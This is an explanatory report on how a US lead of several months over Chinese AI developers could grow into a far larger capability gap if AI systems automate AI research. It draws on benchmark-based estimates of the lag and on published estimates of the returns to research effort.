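# How much capability gap a months-long US lead in AI would produce if AI automates AI research

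## What a lead is and why it might grow

US companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, puts the American systems "at least several months ahead". A lead of a few months may matter more in AI than in most industries, because AI systems have begun to do the research that leads to better AI systems. If they come to do all of it, progress could become much faster, and a country six months behind could face systems that are years ahead of its own. The number of years can be calculated, but researchers know the inputs only roughly.

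### Compute and software

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek make models. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, an enormous list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer sets the weights by training the model, first to predict text, mostly from the internet, and then to do tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check whether an attempt worked. Training takes many specialised chips. Developers also need the same kinds of chips to run the finished model for customers and to run the many smaller experiments that show which ideas are worth using in the next model.

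Compute is the computing power that these chips supply, and more of it makes better models fairly predictably. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrates this with round numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025): a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

Software is the other ingredient. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the data, algorithms, code and working processes that go into AI research and development (R&D). Better software lowers the cost of reaching any given level of capability. In Amodei's example, a twofold improvement cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. Developers usually still spend the same amount and get a better model. Gains of around 1.2-fold are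 common, and tenfold gains happen occasionally. In early 2025, Amodei guessed that these gains, together with better hardware, added up to roughly a factor of four a year.

The software level is how much AI capability or AI labour a fixed stock of chips yields with current algorithms, data and training methods. If it doubles, the same data centre can do twice the work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, says that better algorithms accounted for about half of AI progress when it was written.

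Software progress depends on compute, though, because researchers find improvements by running experiments, which use chips. Anthropic describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". A country with fewer chips therefore trains smaller models and also learns more slowly how to train good ones.

### When AI does the research

Until recently, people did nearly all the thinking in this process. They chose the idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and decided what the result meant. Much of that has changed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems' share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's R&D work with people supervising only at a high level, and by August it did 26%. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks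 that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

AI research is fully automated when AI systems can do all the research work that human staff do at an AI developer. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, think people should take seriously the possibility that this will happen within a few years. The immediate effect would be a larger research workforce. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

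The second effect is a feedback loop in which the larger workforce improves the software, better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, and those researchers improve the software again. The mathematician I. J. Good described the general idea in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

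Better chips could also drive a loop of this kind, but slowly. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives delays of about three months to train a new leading model, many months to bring a new chip technology into production, and years to build a chip factory. Forethought therefore expects the software loop to run first. A software intelligence explosion occurs if that loop alone keeps AI progress accelerating while the stock of chips stays fixed.

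"Keep accelerating" is a stronger condition than "go faster". Automating research would give progress a push, and afterwards the pace might go on rising or might sink back. Chan and colleagues list four things that could hold it down:

- improvements get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work;
- compute for experiments, or data for training, runs short;
- a few tasks resist automation and everything else waits for them;
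- some steps simply take time, above all training runs, which can last three months or more.

In 2025, Forethought roughly estimated a 50% chance that the software loop by itself would be strong enough to sustain acceleration, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. The size of the American lead depends heavily on whether the loop is that strong.

A lead could still turn into a large gap even if research did not keep accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver "a decade of human-only progress each year".

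### Three things "lead" can mean

People who argue about the American lead often have different quantities in mind.

The most common measure of a lead is clock time, the number of months between when the leader reaches a level of capability and when the follower reaches it. "Lead" and "lag" have this meaning from here on. Anthropic uses this measure when it imagines a 2028 American model that China does not match until 2029 or 2030.

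A lead can also be measured as the ratio between the two sides' systems at one moment, which is one way to state the capability gap. If the American software level is eight times the Chinese one, a Chinese developer needs eight times the chips to do the same work, assuming its systems can do that work at all.

Another way to measure the gap is in years of progress at the pace before AI did the research. *AI 2027* measures speed this way. Its "AI R&D progress multiplier" is 1.5 if a developer makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI's help as it would in a week and a half without it.

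When progress is steady, the three quantities move together, so the choice among them hardly matters. If the pace rises tenfold, six months brings as much progress as five years did before.

The table follows this example month by month. The example is an illustration, not taken from a published model. The leader starts six months ahead, and both sides' software improves fourfold a year, a round number near Amodei's guess. The leader then automates its research and moves ten times as fast. Six months later, the follower reaches the level at which the leader automated and speeds up by the same factor.

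| Months since the leader sped up | Lead in clock time | Gap in progress at the old pace | Ratio of software levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 2 |
| 1 | 6 months | 15 months | about 6 |
| 3 | 6 months | 33 months | about 45 |
| 6 | 6 months | 5 years | about 1,000 |
| 12 | 6 months | 5 years | about 1,000 |

The lead stays at six months throughout, but the capability gap grows because the leader makes more progress in that time. In each month that only the leader has automated research, it gains nine months of progress on the follower. Once both have automated it, the gap stays at five years of progress. If the leader's pace had kept rising, the gap would have kept widening.

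A ratio of 1,000 in software level means that a chip yields 1,000 times as much work, not that the AI is "a thousand times as intelligent", a phrase with no agreed meaning. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly for years. Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially, and neither scale is the true measure of their ability. Counting work per chip avoids part of this problem, but Ord warns that a model built on software level describes an explosion of AI labour more than one of intelligence.

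A lead measured in years of progress at the old pace is easier to picture, but it can also mislead. Those years refer to what human researchers would have achieved, given the diminishing returns they too would have met. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a model of a given quality has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the improvements ran out. In that case, the leader could gain at most five to ten years of progress at the old pace.

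### Who expects the lead to last

In January 2025, Amodei raised an optimistic possibility for the US. If export controls kept China from getting millions of advanced chips, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems could help make smarter AI systems.

In a 2026 paper, his company, Anthropic, goes further. It says that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It expects the follower to reach each level of capability a growing number of months after the leader, provided that governments stop chip smuggling, close off China's use of data centres abroad and curb distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. By the table's arithmetic, a lead of 12 to 24 months would equal ten to twenty years of progress at the old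 pace, instead of five. Anthropic sells AI models and campaigns for the controls its forecast depends on, and it argues for compounding without a quantitative model of how fast it would happen.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects the lead to change much less. In its scenario China steals American secrets and model weights but stays three to six months behind through 2028, "never able to fully close the gap". In its summary of *AI 2027*, the group still expects the leading country to gain a "decisive technological and military advantage" by default. Both can be true only because progress speeds up, so that a lead of the same length becomes a larger gap in capability. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, applies the same reasoning to freely downloadable models in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He puts them a year or two behind the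 leading companies and expects the intelligence explosion to last only a year or two. When the leaders' systems pass the human level, the downloadable ones would therefore still be only somewhat better than the best systems of 2025.

Ord reasons similarly. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview he recorded in July 2026, under steady progress "a lab that starts one year behind stays roughly one year behind". If progress accelerates sharply, the first lab to set off the loop could be "many effective years ahead". Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but unlikely. He suspects that the need to choose the right experiments and invent new concepts may hold research back long after AI has taken over the coding.

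Chan and colleagues write that a state could turn "a modest lead in military R&D or operations into a decisive one", but that the spread of technology from leader to follower could help keep power in check.

Parker Whitfill, an economist who has co-written work on whether an intelligence explosion is feasible, disagrees with the rest about that spread. He says it "seems non-obvious" that self-improvement would secure the American lead. Suppose OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower who can use GPT-8 could immediately use it to develop GPT-9, without paying to train GPT-7 or GPT-8. The follower would then be ahead, having spent far less. Whitfill is disputing the table's assumption that the follower must repeat every step the leader took, and his argument does not require progress to be slow.

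This all depends on whether followers have access to the leader's newest system. Alexander expects AI companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion because they would rather use the chips for research, and followers could not rent the unreleased models. But Anthropic accepts much of Whitfill's point. It says Chinese developers have stayed so close with so few chips by smuggling or renting American ones, distilling American models and using those models as research tools. Anthropic and Whitfill disagree about whether the leader can cut off that access.

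### The order of the calculation

Almost all the published models of an intelligence explosion describe a single developer. Applying them to two countries takes further arithmetic, and the two-country examples in the following sections are original to them. The steps run in this order:

1. Measure the present lead in months.
2. Choose an equation for the growth of the software level, and set the returns to research effort: how much additional progress more research brings once improvements become harder to find. Whether progress accelerates after full automation depends on this number.
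3. Decide when the acceleration starts and when it ends. A leader that runs out of improvements stands still while the follower catches up.
4. Allow for a shortage of compute. A million AI researchers who share the chips of a thousand human ones cannot run a thousand times as many experiments.
5. Give the two countries different amounts of compute, so that the follower climbs more slowly and the lead itself begins to stretch.
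6. Subtract what the follower can buy or copy, which is Whitfill's objection in numbers.
7. Subtract what it can steal, from research secrets up to the weights of a finished model.
8. Compare the result with a simulation of two competing blocs, for leads of 3 to 24 months, and ask what a gap of that size is worth in practice.

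## Measuring the American lead in months

Nobody can observe the American lead directly, so testers estimate it. They give many models the same tests, combine each model's results into one score, and find when an American model first reached the score of the best Chinese model. The time from then until the Chinese model's release is the estimated lead. Each step involves choices, and in 2026 different choices produced estimates ranging from a couple of weeks to ten months.

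### Eight months, step by step

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. Anyone can download V4 Pro's weights, so CAISI could run the model on chips it controlled.

CAISI used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to score the answers. The table gives the percentage of tasks that V4 Pro and two American models each solved. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April.

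| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real code) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience (olympiad and research-level problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
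| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 (school contest) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 (school contest) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 (school contest) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but trails it by more than 30 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and the puzzles.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from exam marking called item response theory. Solving a hard task should count for more than solving an easy one, but the only evidence of a task's difficulty is which models solve it. The method therefore estimates ability and difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

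p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, some of them older than the nine in the table. It weighted the five domains equally and expressed ability on an Elo scale, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

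The last step is to compare release dates. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's successive best models, and the American line is about eight months ahead.

The margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the best American score rose by roughly 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a 28-point error would change the estimated lead by about half a month. The choice of tests can change the estimate much more.

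### Which tests count

DeepSeek's published results suggest a smaller gap. CAISI interprets them as showing that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 roughly three to six months behind the leading models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The paper compares V4 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, all released in November or December 2025.

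The table above shows how honest scores can support both pictures. Across all nine benchmarks, GPT-5.5 averages 87%, Opus 4.6 77% and V4 Pro 72%. Across the six that remain without the hacking challenges, PortBench and the puzzles, GPT-5.5 averages 92%, V4 Pro 88% and Opus 4.6 87%. On those six, V4 Pro looks level with Opus 4.6, a model two months old.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. That is a good reason to trust CAISI's figure more, but the way CAISI weights its benchmarks is debatable too. Abstract reasoning has only one benchmark, a set of puzzles, so the puzzles count for about as much as the three mathematics contests together. Someone who doubts that puzzles measure much of the ability to do AI research could reasonably estimate a lead shorter than eight months. PortBench is harder to discount, because AI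 research involves a lot of programming.

Unlike most of the other tests, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also use tasks that CAISI and the puzzles' makers keep private. Public tasks can leak into a model's training data (contamination), and developers can tune their models towards well-known tests. Both raise scores more than they raise ability. The Chinese company Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% of the older Opus 4.6.

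*How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found the same pattern. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Contamination may not explain all of the difference. PortBench and the puzzles are also much harder for these models than the mathematics contests are, so V4 Pro may do worse on them partly because it is weaker at hard tasks.

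### Which date counts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long ago the best American model had been at that level, treating scores within one point as equal. Through 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14. The 14-month lag ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it.

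A newer analysis by Epoch AI found a lag of four months between January and May 2026. It compares open models with closed ones, which is close to comparing China with the United States because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also puts the lag at four months.

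Epoch's four-month figure depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with an older closed one. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch scored it at 151.6. The first American model to beat that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release and six months behind by late May, because a lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Most news stories about the lead appear just after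 a Chinese release, when the lag is smallest.

### Why 3% is not a number of months

In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the performance gap between US and Chinese models had fallen to about 3%, the lowest on record. The estimate comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that its earlier estimates were 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts also pointed to Chinese models' places on LiveBench, a public ranking of language models.

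Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported an even smaller gap, with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. It concluded that the gap "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Stanford compared scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers (Rogelberg, Fortune, 2026).

A percentage gap in test scores shrinks as a test becomes too easy, even if the lag stays the same. For example, the 460-point difference in ability between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro would put V4 Pro about 43 percentage points behind on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 50% of the time. The same 460-point difference would put it 11 or 12 percentage points behind on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, and just over one percentage point behind at 99.9%.

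Another problem with Arena scores is that they are Elo ratings, which have an arbitrary zero, so the difference in points matters rather than the percentage. On CAISI's Elo scale, V4 Pro's 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 20%, but no model's chance of solving anything would change. If the leader's Arena score were 1,500, a 2.7% deficit would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

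Converting any of these gaps into months also requires knowing how fast the leader is improving on the same scale. A 3% gap is two weeks if the best American score rises by 6% a month, but six months if it rises by half a percent a month.

China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, as saying that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. This is an expert's judgement, not a calculation from test scores. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, calls the two countries' models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but sees Chinese weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use. CAISI's table shows a similar pattern.

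### The argument over Kimi K3

Disagreement about the lead was widest after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the web pages and apps that users see). In Arena's general text ranking, it beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios noted that before K3's release, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead.

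Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The article's headline put the gap at a "couple of weeks". The article quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that K3 had toppled the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months.

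Moonshot's own figures were less sweeping. It selected 35 benchmarks and published results on them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Fable 5 matched or beat K3 on the other 23.

Government testers found a large gap in hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also asked models to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models became able to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. K3 beat GLM-5.2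 on both tests. The study does not estimate the lag in months, and it covers only cyber skills, where Chinese models have often been weakest.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated the overall lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six. He added that this is "less months than before, but the months are denser now", because American developers were making more progress each month.

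Votes on chat answers and web pages are weak evidence about which country could automate research first. Long tasks that a model must complete on its own, such as the network attack, are more relevant, and K3 was clearly behind on that one. But K3 was a real advance, and the eight-month lag measured on V4 Pro in April had probably shrunk by July.

### Models that nobody outside can test

CAISI's comparison of V4 Pro with American models covers only models that the public could use. A company that automates its research will use its best internal model, whether or not it has released it. The lead that matters for an intelligence explosion is therefore the one between internal systems, and it follows from the public lag and the delay between finishing a model and releasing it:

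internal lead = public lag + American release delay − Chinese release delay

If the public lag is six months, American companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one, the internal lead is eight months.

*It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, an online forum comment, estimates the gap using a case from spring 2026. Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K2.6, released in April, slightly higher than Opus 4.6, released in February, which suggests a lag of about two months. But Anthropic was already using a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it. The commenter concludes that the true gap was about six months. The date when Moonshot finished K2.6 is a guess, and one case cannot establish a typical delay.

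In CAISI's tests, the advantage of a preview version of Mythos varied widely by task. It scored 57% on the browser flaws, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. On PortBench it scored 80%, barely above GPT-5.5's 78%. A hidden model can therefore add months to the lead in one skill and almost nothing in another.

Epoch also warns that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so its four-month estimate may be too low. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too. If American companies stopped releasing models so they could use their chips for research, as Scott Alexander expects, the public lag could fall to zero while the internal lead grew.

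### Has the lag grown or shrunk?

CAISI's earliest studies of Chinese models gave no lag in months. In September 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek furthest behind in software and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Two months later, it found Kimi K2 Thinking still below Opus 4, which was then more than five months old, on multi-step cyber and software tasks. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is easier to convert into months. It found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber skills to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

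Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI instead found that the gap had grown slightly from its earlier estimate of three months on average, which used data up to October 2025.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall lag on release | 8 months (V4 Pro, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) | Narrower |
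| UK AI Security Institute, open models | 6–10 months (start of 2025) | 4–7 months | Narrower |
| Epoch AI, open models | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Slightly wider |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Smallest in January 2025 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private | Wider |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, score gap | 9% (May 2026) | About 3% (October 2026) | Narrower, but not in months |

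The British institute and *How far behind are open models?* disagree even about the size of the gap at the start of 2025. The institute found open models far behind, while the paper found them closer than at any other time. DeepSeek released R1 that January, and the model was strong at reasoning problems but much weaker at hacking and software tasks, so the measured gap may depend on how much weight each study gave those skills.

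Together, the measures show no steady trend over the two years. The lag probably narrowed between April and July 2026, when GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 came out. It has stayed short partly because China has access to American models through distillation.

More recent evidence points both ways. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, reduced the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence to 3%. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, the state of their chips and software, and a crackdown on distillation. The nine-month figure is the upper limit of a forecast, not a measurement.

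### A range to carry forward

Six months is a reasonable central estimate of the lead, and four to nine months is a reasonable range. CAISI's July result, Epoch's stricter rule and Mowshowitz's median guess all give six months. Epoch's generous rule gives four, which is also Mowshowitz's minimum for Kimi K3. Most of the estimates below four months rest on Arena votes, broad public rankings or tests that developers chose themselves. CAISI estimated eight months for V4 Pro, and private benchmarks give eight to ten. Counting unreleased American models could also raise a public lag of six months to eight or nine.

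The calculations below use a six-month lead as the main case. They also cover three and twelve months, because public tests could be missing a Chinese advance or a large American lead inside the companies.

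## Calculating the gap from returns to research effort

If a follower repeats the leader's path six months later, the capability gap is the leader's progress over those six months. If software improves about sixfold a year, the gap is a factor of about 2.5. Once AI research is fully automated, the gap depends on how fast the leader's software is improving by then and on whether each improvement speeds up or slows down the next.

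### An equation for progress

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month to explain the problem. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. By then the easiest ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes more papers.

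Suppose each researcher writes one paper a month, and one researcher has to write two papers to double the research workforce. The first doubling then takes two months. If the second doubling takes three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still if the number of papers keeps growing by the same factor. If the second doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months, and if the number triples again to 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress then slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. The dividing line is four papers, because the number of papers then grows as fast as the workforce and every doubling takes two months.

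Economists have a standard equation for this contest between a growing workforce and a shrinking supply of easy ideas. It comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the software level and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is research effort, which is roughly the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, meaning the proportional improvement per month:

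growth rate = c · E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually set it lower, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for human researchers, so a hundred times as much effort makes progress only about 30 times as fast. For AI researchers the value could be closer to 1, since the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first.

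The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of the software level halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. A workforce of constant size would then improve software by the same amount every year, so software's percentage growth would fall. Software has kept improving exponentially because AI companies have kept hiring.

### Why the threshold is one

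Full automation changes what E is. Research effort no longer depends on hiring. It depends on how many AI researchers the developer's chips can run, and if the software level doubles, the same chips can run twice as many. E is then proportional to A, and putting A in the place of E gives

growth rate = c · A^(λ−β)

with a different constant c. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and the growth rate rises as the software level rises. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1, slows when r is below 1, and stays exponential when r is exactly 1.

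Equivalently, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In Forethought's example, r is about 1.7 if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and about 0.6 if it takes three times as many.

Here r always means the ratio λ/β. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. With λ at 1 and β at one third, for example, the ratio is 3 and Ord's r is 1.67.

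The step from A to E is somewhat doubtful. Chan and colleagues separate two kinds of software improvement. If new software makes a model of the same ability cheaper to run, the proportionality is exact, because halving the cost doubles the number of researchers. If new software makes training more efficient, developers will typically train a smarter model, which gives them better researchers rather than more. The equation still works if doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling headcount. Chan and colleagues call that assumption "potentially questionable", and nobody has measured it.

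### Measuring r before automation happens

Researchers can estimate r from the past, when people did the work. Suppose software and research effort both grow at steady rates. The growth rate of software is then constant, which means that E^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. So λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software, and therefore

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

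r is the rate of software improvement divided by the growth rate of the workforce, so it is above 1 when software improves faster than the workforce grows. Both rates are hard to estimate.

Forethought relied mostly on Epoch AI's work on image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch compared this with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and got a central estimate for r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best allocation of resources), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large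 problems while the computing workforce grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the method to language models. They had no count of researchers, so they counted papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. They counted a paper towards language models if the database labelled it as both natural language processing and deep learning. For output, they had only an average rate of software progress for each field, which they assumed was constant. Their central estimates of r for language models, image recognition and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Only the 90% interval for language models lies entirely above 1. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which is so wide that it rules out almost nothing.

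Published papers are an odd measure of the effort that goes into a model like GPT-6, because AI companies keep much of their best work secret. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute took roughly two thirds of the research budget, so they gave it two thirds of the weight, which means total research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software improved threefold a year over the same period. Dividing the logarithm of software growth by the logarithm of input growth gives an r of 0.96, half their estimate from language-model papers.

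The newest estimate, from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the cost of running models, which is closer to the quantity in the equation. Tadepalli started from the falling prices of open models that reach a fixed score on GPQA-Diamond, the test of graduate-level science questions. After subtracting improvements in chips, the software gain was about 3.2-fold a year. Because that figure comes from few models over a short period, Tadepalli pooled it with three estimates based on training and settled on 2.5-fold. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07, meaning that twice as much research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

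| Source | What it measures | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Image recognition, from Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition, by papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, by papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, by OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | – |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

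Much of the spread comes from one input, the rate of software progress. Tadepalli's four estimates of it range from 9% a year to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest counts only the gains that do not depend on model size. Used alone, the lowest estimate would give an r of about 0.1, and the highest would give 1.36.

Tadepalli also drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges. In 56% of them, r was above 1. A smaller share, 49%, led to a software intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli models the period before full automation and adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of combinations with the slowest software progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability because the data are too weak.

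### Why r may be lower

All these estimates come from years when AI companies were buying enormous numbers of chips. Some gains that seem to come from researchers may have come from the extra compute, and some improvements work only in large models. These gains would shrink or disappear if the stock of chips were fixed. Forethought's best guess for r was 1 to 4 before adjusting for this and 0.5 to 2 after. If a shortage of chips for experiments also stalls research, Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction would push all their estimates below 1.

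The equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, and some of those steps have to wait for others.

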